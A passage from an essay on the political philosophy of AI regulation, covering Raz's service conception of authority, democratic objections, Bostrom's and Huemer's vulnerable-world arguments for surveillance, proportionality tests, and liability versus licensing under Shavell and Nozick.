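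A regulator needs less competence to use milder instruments. An official can require reports of serious incidents without understanding how a model works, and the agency can learn from those reports. To grant or refuse a licence, however, the agency must judge the model itself. A state could therefore have authority to demand information about frontier models some years before it has authority to decide on their release.

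The main reply to the expertise objection is that a company can know more than the state and still make worse decisions. Hershovitz imagines a sick doctor, Dave, who knows slightly more about his illness than his colleague Eboo does. Dave is too emotionally involved to judge his own case well, so Eboo may have authority over Dave's treatment despite knowing less.

An AI company has a financial stake in whether its model is released. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn the company $4 billion but might cause $100 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $10 billion. Leaving other benefits aside, the release is worthwhile overall only if the probability of the damage is below 4%, but it is profitable for the company at any probability below 40%. A company that knows the probability is exactly 10% therefore has a financial motive to release the model.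 A regulator who knows only that the probability is between 5% and 20% would rightly block the release, because that whole range is above 4%.

But officials have conflicts of interest too. They can expect blame for approving a model that causes a disaster, but very little for blocking one that would have helped people. Some may want to reward friends or punish critics, and Judge Lin found evidence that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. We therefore have to compare the actual regulator with the actual company, and an independent evaluator may be a better judge than either.

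The reply also has a moral part, which would apply even to a company with perfect knowledge and no financial interest. Raz's pharmacologist takes the drug herself. If she sold it to strangers without telling them about the risks, her expertise would be a poor defence. Likewise, an AI company's expertise gives it no right to accept risks on other people's behalf.

As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains, the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". His objection undermines the claim that companies should decide for everyone because they know most, and it applies equally to a regulator whose only credential is that it knows even more.

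### Recognising a legitimate regulator

Raz also required that people be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise their obedience would be haphazard. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they can know this, for three reasons.

One of Placani's reasons is that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, which is different from evidence that it is. This is not wholly convincing, because for Raz, meeting the thesis's conditions is ordinarily what makes an authority legitimate, so evidence that it meets them is also evidence of its legitimacy. Placani's other reasons are harder to answer. People may have no common scale on which to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves. They may also be unable to tell whether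 an authority has improved their decisions, because what would have counted as the right decision is vague.

This vagueness is severe for frontier AI. Rost observes that Raz's theory does not require people to understand an authority's reasoning, because they can judge the authority by its record. But if a regulator has blocked three models and no catastrophe has followed, its record looks the same whether it prevented three disasters or kept three harmless products off the market. People could check smaller matters, such as whether the agency's testers find flaws that other experts later confirm. That would be some evidence of competence, but only weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

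Kirby asks whether people must believe that an authority meets the conditions, and finds passages in Raz that support each answer. If belief is necessary, a company that sincerely thinks the regulator incompetent has no duty to obey it, so the most overconfident companies would have the least duty to obey. If belief is unnecessary, the theory loses some of its appeal, because Raz wanted to show that people who obey an authority are still relying on their own judgment. For a law that protects third parties, the second problem seems less serious, because a stranger's safety should not depend on what a company believes about its regulator.

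General rules create a further difficulty. Quigley imagines a pandemic in which the government has reasonably divided the country into districts and banned travel between them. A woman has a sick relative a few streets away, across a district boundary. She is no expert in epidemics, but she can see that the rule fits her case badly. Quigley calls this accidental expertise, and thinks it shows that nobody can mark out in advance the areas in which a person should defer. A developer whose model is slightly above a computing threshold could be in the same position if the developer knew that the extra computation had added nothing dangerous.

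Quigley would replace Raz's binding orders with a habit of obedience, so that people obey automatically until something prompts them to stop and think. That may work for the woman with the sick relative, but it suits AI companies less well because each would be deciding whether to exempt itself with money at stake. A quick procedure for requesting a waiver would make better use of what the developer knows.

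### The democratic objection

Raz bases the legitimacy of democracy mainly on results, writing that it "relies, for its legitimacy, on its ability to deliver sound decisions". Hershovitz accepts this standard for doctors and guitar teachers but not for governments. Nobody minds how a guitar teacher learned to teach as long as the lessons work, but people do object when a government makes important decisions in secret, even if the decisions are good. Hershovitz would therefore still want to know how a regulator makes its decisions, even if everyone could see that it understood frontier models better than the companies do.

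He gives several reasons for this. Governments shape people's lives, so people who have no say in government have less control over their own lives. People who feel they have no voice may also become alienated or resigned. And moral experts are much harder to identify than medical experts, so respect for people as equals requires letting them take part. Testers might be able to estimate how likely a model is to assist in a cyberattack, but their training gives them no special standing to decide whether to accept that risk for the sake of faster medical research.

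Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that democracy and expertise conflict deeply, because democracy counts everyone's voice equally, whereas expertise by its nature belongs to a few. Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, bases democratic authority on public equality, which in Rost's summary means that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. The unpublished American framework for AI releases would fail this requirement as well as Locke's, because outsiders could not tell whose interests the officials had considered. A company that releases a dangerous model on its own does no better, since it decides for millions of people without consulting them.

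A defective procedure remains defective when the threat grows. For example, a general who seizes power during an epidemic is still unelected if the epidemic gets worse.

A defender of Raz might answer the objection by saying that people have a reason to follow fair procedures, and that a democratic authority helps them act on it. Hershovitz replies that this would make the normal justification thesis empty, because it would then be consistent with whichever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true. The thesis is about whether a directive on drugs, for example, leads people to better decisions about drugs, not whether they made those decisions in the proper way.

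Hershovitz thinks results matter as well as procedure. Voters choose representatives partly to study questions they have no time to study themselves, and a fair procedure that kept producing disasters would undermine the values that made it attractive. He does not say how bad the results would have to be, which leaves room for the claim that an extreme risk could override democracy. Raz grants that the value of participation may justify accepting somewhat worse decisions. Both therefore give procedure some weight, but Hershovitz gives it more.

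The objection also doesn't rule out expert agencies. Democracies delegate power to unelected central banks and regulators, and Rost explains that this works because the legislature can monitor an agency, assess its performance and take the power back. Rost's main subject is a hypothetical government role for a superintelligent machine, which humans could not monitor this way. A milder version of the same problem would arise if an agency regulating AI, or the legislature overseeing it, had to rely on AI companies for nearly all its information.

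German constitutional law ties the exercise of public power to voters. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that officials need explicit statutory authority before they may interfere with freedom or property, and that their appointments must trace back to a government that parliament chose. A private body may sometimes exercise public powers because of its superior expertise, but this exception needs explicit justification.

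Engel also describes the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from the people's choice of those who govern, and output legitimacy, which comes from success in solving public problems. Supporters of the European Union appealed to output legitimacy to answer critics who thought its institutions were too remote from voters. Other scholars later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the way officials make and apply rules. Engel treats all three as explanations of why people accept a government. In the debate about moral justification, Raz is closer to the output side and Hershovitz to the input side.

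In a laboratory experiment, Engel and his colleagues tested what people care about. Participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to charities on a list of ten. By default, the experimenters chose the recipient at random, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. The more influence they had, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most also believed, correctly, that they would find the recipients others favoured acceptable. Engel concludes that participants wanted input mainly to get the output they preferred.

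The result is a reason not to assume that people value a vote for its own sake. But most participants were students making small donations, and they largely agreed about which results were good. People disagree far more about how much AI risk to accept, and successful prevention is hard to see, so an AI regulator will struggle to win acceptance by results alone. The experiment also cannot settle the moral question, because people might value a fair procedure less than they should.

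### The right to exercise stricter control

Hershovitz thinks that a political system can be more or less democratic, and that defects such as corrupt election finance make a government less legitimate. Legitimacy can therefore come in degrees, but how much a government has depends on how fairly it decides and how well it judges. It does not automatically gain legitimacy when the thing it regulates is more dangerous.

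In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that those who use power must pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it. He is writing about the algorithms through which people now deal with one another, but the same requirements apply to a state that controls AI developers. A growing threat can steadily strengthen the state's justification for preventing harm, but it does not make the state's procedures more legitimate or give the state more authority.

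In a real emergency, a good purpose may be enough to justify coercion. Anyone may restrain a man who is about to release a virus, even without any general authority over him. A licensing system needs more than a good purpose, because it requires companies to obey year after year, including when they disagree and no disaster is imminent. A government that wants to move frontier models into a licensing tier therefore needs testers who are competent to judge the models and an openly made law that gives them that job.

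## The argument from cheap means of mass destruction

A licence restrains people whom the government can identify and who have something to lose, so it would do little about a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that if such a weapon were possible, civilisation might survive only if states could watch almost everyone. The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) and asks readers to help him find a way to avoid it. Both extend Hobbes's premise that the weakest person can kill the strongest to a case in which the weakest could kill everyone. Unlike Hobbes, they think how much power the state needs depends on what technology people have.

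### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, a metal object and some glass were enough. In that world, Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The police could not have removed every battery and pane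 of glass from the economy either. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, attackers destroy many cities, people flee the rest, and governments rely on informers, raids and perhaps summary executions to keep the materials out of private hands.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

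- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing even what more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

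Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause it | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first |
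| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If five people could spend that year making a pathogen that would kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

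### What Bostrom concludes about state power

Bostrom reaches his conclusion by eliminating milder remedies. Censorship only delays the problem, because others can make the same discovery. Control of materials fails if the materials are already everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. The remaining general remedy for Type 1 is preventive policing good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious.

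Type 2a dangers call for global governance, because domestic policing would not stop a government from striking first. Some Type 1 dangers need both policing and global governance, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would leave every other country exposed.

A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, though he acknowledges that this could make oppression more likely. In a graduated scheme, it would mean giving the state the means to use its most severe powers before any trigger had been met.

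He presents all this as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He deliberately says little about the reasons against. His conclusion concerns what the world would need, not who has the right to provide it. He says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a rescue plan on everyone else, even by means that were not fully legitimate.

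### Huemer's argument, premise by premise

Huemer does not defend censorship or concentration camps, despite his title. He defends a "pretty intrusive state", by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Human extinction would be extraordinarily bad.
2. As technology advances, it lets its users produce larger effects.
3. It also lets them do so at a lower cost in money, time and expertise.
4. Almost any technology that can do great good can be perverted to do great harm.
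5. So a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
6. People are so diverse that somebody will want to.
7. So humanity will be destroyed unless something stops that person.

To support premise 1, Huemer supposes that the population stays at 8 billion for the next million years and that each person lives for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Some philosophers would refuse to count people who may never exist, but the argument doesn't depend on counting them. If premises 5 and 6 are true, protecting the 8 billion people already alive is reason enough to act.

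Premises 2 to 4 describe a familiar pattern. Airliners carry people quickly and cheaply, and terrorists used them to kill thousands. A cheap device for genetic engineering might let amateurs design better kittens, but also a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. Premise 5 does not strictly follow, however, because effects can keep growing without ever becoming large enough to kill everyone, and costs can keep falling without reaching a level everyone can afford. Bostrom notes that only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima.

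In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. Many people in technology said this was happening with germs, bombs or computers, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of these. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. By one index of lethality per dollar, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

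This is good evidence that the world had not been growing steadily more vulnerable up to 2018, but much weaker evidence about a technology nobody has invented. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an American military chief who knew a great deal about explosives, was sure that the atomic bomb, which relied on physics only a few decades old, would never go off. Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that might ever exist. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such easy catastrophes are extremely unlikely to become possible, and he thinks most people assume this without arguing for it.

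Hanson's other objection is about policy. Lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that calls for more government against an equally unlikely one that calls for less.

### Motive and access

Huemer's premise about diversity needs very little pessimism about human nature. If one person in a billion would destroy the world given the chance, a population of 8 billion contains about eight such people. More generally, if each of *N* people with the means has an independent probability *p* of having the motive, the probability that at least one of them has it is

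1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For *p* at one in a billion and *N* at 8 billion, this is above 99.9%.

Having a motive does not guarantee success. If each of the eight had a 5% chance of carrying out the plan, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 34%. That is horrifying but far from the certainty Huemer expects, and the probability depends heavily on how easy the method really is.

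The formula also shows why access is so important. If only 10,000 people could use the technology, the probability that one of them had the motive would fall to about 0.001%. Bostrom is more pessimistic about motives and thinks that more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter. Even then the figure for 10,000 people would be about 1%. (People with access may not be typical, of course. Screening could make them safer than average, while attackers might take jobs in laboratories on purpose.)

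Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of malicious people would achieve much. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand to devastate civilisation, and if each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers removes only 5% or 10% of the risk. Restricting access to the means of mass destruction could achieve more, because cutting the number of people with access from 8 billion to 10,000 is equivalent to almost twenty halvings. Much therefore depends on whether governments can restrict access without monitoring everyone.

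### Restricting a few inputs

Huemer grants that targeted restrictions have worked so far, because few technologies could kill millions. He expects such restrictions to fail once many more of these technologies exist, since nobody will be able to foresee every method of attack and control what each one requires.

The same ignorance would weaken surveillance. An officer who does not know that a certain arrangement of glass and metal is a bomb would not recognise that someone was building one. Bostrom accepts that preventive policing depends on whether observers can tell preparations for an attack from innocent behaviour. Universal monitoring might still catch people who talk about their plans, but it cannot fully replace knowing what is dangerous.

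In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers map how possible technologies depend on one another, so that governments could identify catastrophically dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. A partial map could help regulators decide where to look first, but a detailed one would also help attackers, and it would be most likely to miss the most surprising discoveries.

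Nuclear weapons show how well controlling a single input can work. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said a crude device would need little beyond plutonium, explosives and things from a hardware shop. The protection is that plutonium is hard to make and internationally controlled. This works because plutonium is indispensable to such a device and few people have an innocent use for it.

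Biology is a harder case, but Bostrom suggests similar measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do the most dangerous work. He regards these measures as sensible first steps that would cover only some threats, perhaps temporarily. That assessment is fair if the aim is protection against every possible black ball, but a government with evidence of only one should not need to monitor everyone to control it.

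### Attack and defence

Huemer also doubts defensive technology, because he thinks destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He gives an example from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union considered building a missile shield, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles, because they cost less than the defences needed to stop them. The Soviets dropped the idea.

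The example fits two superpowers better than it fits a lone fanatic. If an attack costs $1,000 and stopping it costs $100,000, a rich state can still afford to stop many attacks, and the fanatic cannot respond by building ten thousand missiles. His advantage is that he can choose where to strike, so a defence that must guard every target separately will remain expensive.

Defence sometimes becomes cheaper too. Once someone has written a fix for a software flaw, copying it to a million computers costs almost nothing. Vaccines are harder to distribute, because factories have to make every dose and nurses have to inject it while the disease is spreading. Nielsen adds that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings, a fire brigade and laws that require exits, and a pathogen's danger depends on how well people's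 immune systems can respond to it.

So premise 5 could be true in one decade and false in the next. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, although for nuclear weapons this may never happen. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which can at least shorten the interval between them. Nielsen worries that markets supply too little protection, because someone who prevents an epidemic cannot charge everyone who would have caught the disease. He suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI. Huemer has not shown that defence must fail, though it still might.

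### The danger from the state

Governments can also destroy civilisation, and until now only they have had the means. Huemer accepts this in his replies to readers, but answers that humanity would almost certainly be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it, and would last far longer if only the largest governments could. A large group is much less likely than its strangest member to want everyone dead.

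Huemer is probably right about those two worlds, but they are not the only choices. A state can restrict a weapon without watching the whole population. A state could also cause an existential catastrophe without causing extinction, by becoming a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The 100 trillion future lives in his calculation would then be lived under that dictatorship.

Suppose, with invented figures, that targeted controls leave a 0.3% yearly risk of catastrophe caused by individuals. Universal surveillance would cut this to 0.1% but add a 0.4% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, raising the total risk to 0.5%. In the world of easy nukes, targeted controls might leave a risk close to 100%, and universal surveillance would clearly be worth having. The case for universal surveillance therefore depends on evidence that milder controls leave a very large risk.

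Ćirković adds that surveillance might create the enemies it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is poor evidence about how people become terrorists. Also, even doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk only modestly on Bostrom's assumption about numbers.

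Better design might make surveillance less dangerous. Bostrom suggests systems that work only when several independent bodies agree, and that show officials only what they need to see. Nielsen asks whether surveillance could reliably suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He points out that most existing systems have little outside oversight, so they could be improved a lot. Neither of them has a working design, though, and Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's version and suspects that there are other solutions.

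### Whether extreme risk is a reason to give up democracy

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), extend the argument from how much power the state should have to who should hold it. They start from John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary parties choose the principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought the parties would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote per person. Porter and Gibbons point out that the parties also do not know which generation they belong to. The parties would therefore want earlier generations to have guarded against extinction, since people who are dead or permanently oppressed cannot use their other rights.

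Democracies may be bad at managing complicated risks. One vote rarely changes anything, so voters have little reason to study these risks or correct their own biases, and politicians gain more from benefits that appear before the next election. Porter and Gibbons argue that because nobody knows which system would be better, the parties have a reason to permit experiments, such as giving better-informed citizens more influence or choosing legislators by lot, while keeping the other basic liberties. They consider this reason significant but not necessarily decisive, and they set aside Rawls's argument that equal political rights support people's self-respect.

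They also answer some obvious objections. Existing democracies generally outperform existing autocracies, but they may do so because of their liberal institutions rather than their elections, and the comparison is weak evidence about how untried liberal systems would perform. Reforms such as an ombudsman for future generations might help, but voters could remain as ignorant about the distant future as they are about the present.

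A more serious reply is that an experiment is useful only if people can end it when it fails. Elections let citizens peacefully remove a government that does not want to go. A ruling group that had disenfranchised its critics could declare the experiment a success, and the liberties that Porter and Gibbons want to keep would depend on that group's goodwill. Porter and Gibbons count inescapable oppression as an existential catastrophe, so the parties' fear of such catastrophes is a reason to insist on democracy. Doubt that democracy *always* minimises the risk is also a weak reason to drop it, because the same doubt applies to every system, and to freedom of speech.

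The parties could get much of the benefit while giving up less. Rawls allowed constitutions to limit majorities through devices such as judicial review, and a democracy can likewise give an expert agency a long-term task while keeping the right to replace its leaders. Porter and Gibbons doubt that such devices would reduce the risk as far as possible. They may be right, but giving up the power to reverse the choice would be worthwhile only if the untested system were fairly certain to bring a large improvement.

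### How much of AI the argument covers

The argument for watching everyone applies to destructive means that many people could obtain and use. A tool that ranks job applications is not such a means, so any case for regulating it has to rest on other grounds. Bostrom also intends these powers for suppressing acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as releasing a plague, which more than 99% of people may oppose. There is no such agreement about most uses of AI.

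A biological-design model that anyone can download comes closest to a Type 1 vulnerability. Unlike plutonium, it costs almost nothing to copy, so the state has to act before release or control a later step, such as the supply of made-to-order DNA. How close the model comes also depends on how much skill and equipment its users need. If it helps only experts with a well-equipped laboratory, the people to worry about number in the thousands, and checks on laboratories and suppliers may be enough. If it would let an untrained person cause a pandemic, the case for preventing its release is very strong.

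A frontier model that is still inside a company raises a different problem, which is how to get rivals to show restraint. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible Type 2a vulnerability. Holding a few companies and governments to common limits may require intrusive inspection of their data centres, but not of people's homes.

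## How strict a control a given risk can justify

Bostrom and Huemer argue from the size of a threat to the amount of power needed to meet it. They say little about how a government should choose between two measures that would both reduce the threat. Courts have a test for this. German judges began developing it in the nineteenth century to review police orders, and courts in much of Europe, Canada and elsewhere now use versions of it. Under this proportionality test, a restriction must pass four steps:

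- Aim: the restriction serves a purpose that the state may properly pursue.
- Suitability: it actually helps to achieve that purpose.
- Necessity: no milder measure would achieve it as well.
- Balance: what people gain from the restriction outweighs what they lose.

As Ebers (2024) notes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the European Union's treaties similarly forbid measures that go beyond what their objectives require, and the AI Act's graded duties are meant to respect that limit.

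### Two systems put to the test

A severe threat is enough to justify a restriction only at the first step. A government may try to prevent an epidemic, but a particular ban might not prevent one, a gentler rule might work just as well, or the ban's drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. Severity matters again at the balancing step, but only in proportion to how much the restriction reduces the risk. If a ban lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%, the reduction in risk is worth $100 million.

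Suppose a regulator wants to ban recruitment tools that mark down people with gaps in their employment. The aim is proper, because the state may protect mothers from discrimination. Suitability is less certain, since employers would go back to human readers, who may dislike gaps just as much. The ban probably fails the necessity step. If yearly audits with published results would make suppliers correct the ranking, the regulator can protect applicants without banning the software. A $50,000 audit of a tool that ranks a million people a year would cost five cents per applicant, so it should easily pass the balancing step.

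For the frontier model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the aim is at least as strong, but the other steps are harder. A ban on release works only as far as it keeps the capability away from attackers. It may gain some time, but it doesn't stop thieves from copying the model or foreign rivals from building a similar one. The company could instead check who its customers are, release the model first to hospitals, banks and software makers, and open it to the public once those organizations had fixed the worst flaws. If this staged release stopped as many attacks as a ban, the ban would be unnecessary.

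The milder measure is usually slightly less effective. If the necessity step compares only equally effective measures, nearly every harsh measure will pass it, because the harsh one nearly always prevents a few more attacks. The decision then depends on the balancing step. If a ban would prevent $2 billion more damage than a staged release but leave flaws unrepaired that cost the public $3 billion, it fails this step. If it would prevent $20 billion more damage at the same cost, it passes. Severity can therefore change the outcome, but only once someone has estimated what each measure would achieve.

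In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues object that a draft of the AI Act places a system in a tier mainly because of its technology and broad field of use, as if its effect on people's rights were already known. They would instead describe a realistic scenario, including who is exposed and how vulnerable they are, and then apply a version of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy's proportionality test to see whether the tier's duties are grossly disproportionate in that scenario. Two similar ranking tools might then belong in different tiers. This would be fairer to suppliers of harmless tools, but a company that sells one tool to 500 employers would find it much harder to know its duties in advance.

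### Prevention in advance or payment afterwards

To justify a licence, a regulator often has to show that it would work better than ordinary liability, a milder measure that lets a developer do what it likes but makes it pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risk better than officials do, because it leaves the decision to the companies. It also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to check everyone. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims would probably never sue.

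An example with invented figures shows why the ability to pay is so important. A precaution, such as six weeks of extra testing, costs a company $0.5 billion and cuts the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. To society it is worth

(1% − 0.2%) × $200 billion = $1.6 billion,

so the company ought to take it. But the company has only $10 billion in assets, and no court can make it pay more than that. The precaution therefore lowers its expected liability by 0.8% of $10 billion, or $0.08 billion. If it cares only about profit, it will not spend $0.5 billion to save $0.08 billion, and it will skip the tests unless the law requires them.

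Now suppose the worst possible harm is $5 billion. The company could pay for all of it, so the tests save the company as much as they save society, which is $0.04 billion. They still cost $0.5 billion, so the company won't run them, and nobody should want it to. Liability has produced the right result, and a duty to test in advance would waste $0.46 billion.

More generally, let *d* be the reduction in probability, *c* the cost of the precaution, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets. Society benefits from the precaution when *d* × *H* exceeds *c*. The company takes it when *d* multiplied by the smaller of *H* and *A* exceeds *c*. In this example, the company runs the tests only if its assets exceed $62.5 billion. A company with $70 billion would therefore run them, even though it could not pay for a $200 billion disaster either.

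Even a wealthy company has too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. *Before Leviathan Wakes* describes a hypothetical $5 trillion cyberattack and a company worth $800 billion. Society should be willing to spend up to $40 billion to reduce the probability of the attack by a given amount, but the company would spend at most $6.4 billion for the same reduction because it can't lose more than it is worth.

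Liability can also fail when the harm is small. Suppose that a supplier could correct a bias in its recruitment tool for $1 million and save applicants $4 million in lost wages. If rejected applicants recover only a tenth of their losses, because few of them learn how the tool ranked them, the correction would save the supplier only $0.4 million in damages, so the supplier leaves the bias in place. This is a good reason to audit the tool in advance, but a regulator that set tiers by severity alone would overlook it.

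Shavell (2005) later studied minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance, both of which would leave a company free to design its own product. He pointed out that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. His model is about individuals, but he expected many of its conclusions to apply to firms.

Requiring $62.5 billion in assets would make the company in the example careful but would also shut out universities and small developers. Insurance would be easier to obtain, though few insurers could promise $200 billion. An insurer that could judge a company's testing might charge careless companies more. If it could not, careful and careless companies would pay the same premium, and the incentive to test would disappear.

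Rules set in advance sometimes help developers too. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) consider courts that make mistakes. If a careful company can still lose a lawsuit, it may stay out of the market, and the public loses products that would have been worth more to others than to the company. A safety standard can then leave everyone better off, provided that companies that meet it pay lower damages or none. This arrangement seems sensible for a recruitment tool, because auditors know how to look for its faults. It is much riskier for a frontier model, because if the standard doesn't cover the real danger, the victims may have nobody to sue.

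### Nozick on acts that might have been harmless

Shavell's model measures harm in money, but no payment can compensate people killed by an epidemic. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks why the law should forbid any act if the person who does it will compensate the victims in full. Much of his answer is that people fear some acts even when they know they would be compensated. You need not worry if you know that somebody may take your car and pay you its full value, but you will be afraid if you know that somebody may break your arm, however generous the payment. Many people would live with that fear without ever being attacked, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick adds that some injuries are beyond compensation and that the attacker may not have the money.

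He also rejects a ban on every act that might violate somebody's rights, because people would then risk punishment for accidents and everyone would lose the benefits of many useful activities. But he finds it surprisingly hard to draw the line between risks to allow and risks to ban. He considers the idea that a risk violates a person's rights when its expected harm reaches a fixed level. The law would then tolerate a lower probability of more serious harms, much as graduated regulation does.

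It is hard to decide where to set the level. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates a person's rights, so the level cannot be above a penny. But a one-in-a-million chance of causing $20,000 of damage has an expected harm of two cents, so a one-penny limit would forbid much ordinary driving. Nozick concludes that nobody working in this tradition has found a principled line.

He therefore considers three ways of treating a risky act. The law can prohibit it, even if it turns out to harm nobody. It can permit the act on the condition that the person compensates anyone harmed, or everyone exposed to the risk. He thinks paying everyone at risk might be fairest, but calculating and making millions of tiny payments would be very expensive. Paying only the victims is far more practical, and it resembles ordinary liability.

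Prohibition can be unfair to the person it restrains. Nozick gives the example of an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society that depends on cars, the ban seriously disadvantages him for the sake of other people's safety. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the people who gain that safety must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis.

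Nozick argues that the public may have a right to forbid the driving only on condition that it compensates the driver. This is his reply to the objection that the public either has a right to forbid the driving, and so owes the driver nothing, or has no such right and should leave him alone. Requiring compensation also discourages pointless bans, because people who gain less from a ban than the driver loses will not want to pay for it.

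The principle covers disadvantages compared with a normal life, not ordinary lost profit. Nozick says that a manufacturer who is barred from using his most profitable process because it endangers the neighbours has no claim to compensation if he can make money in other ways. People also owe no compensation to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

An AI company barred from releasing a model is much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. It can sell other models, so the public owes it nothing for the lost revenue. A small company whose only product was a biological-design model might have a claim to compensation, but Nozick is tentative about such cases.

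Users have a better argument. For a small hospital with no security staff, the restricted cyber model might be the only affordable way to find flaws in its software. As long as nobody has such a model, the hospital's lack of access is normal. Once most hospitals have access and officials still refuse it to this one, the refusal begins to resemble the driving ban. The government could compensate the hospital by paying approved experts to run the model on its systems, much as a taxi replaces driving. Taxpayers would pay for this, which seems right because they gain the security.

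Nozick also notes that acts can be dangerous together even if each is safe enough to permit. If fifty developers each release a model with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5%. A regulator who approves each model separately may never notice this combined risk. Yet banning all fifty could be needlessly strict, and Nozick argues that in a state of nature nobody would have the right to choose which ones may continue. A legislature could make that choice only if it has an authority that Nozick's individuals lack.

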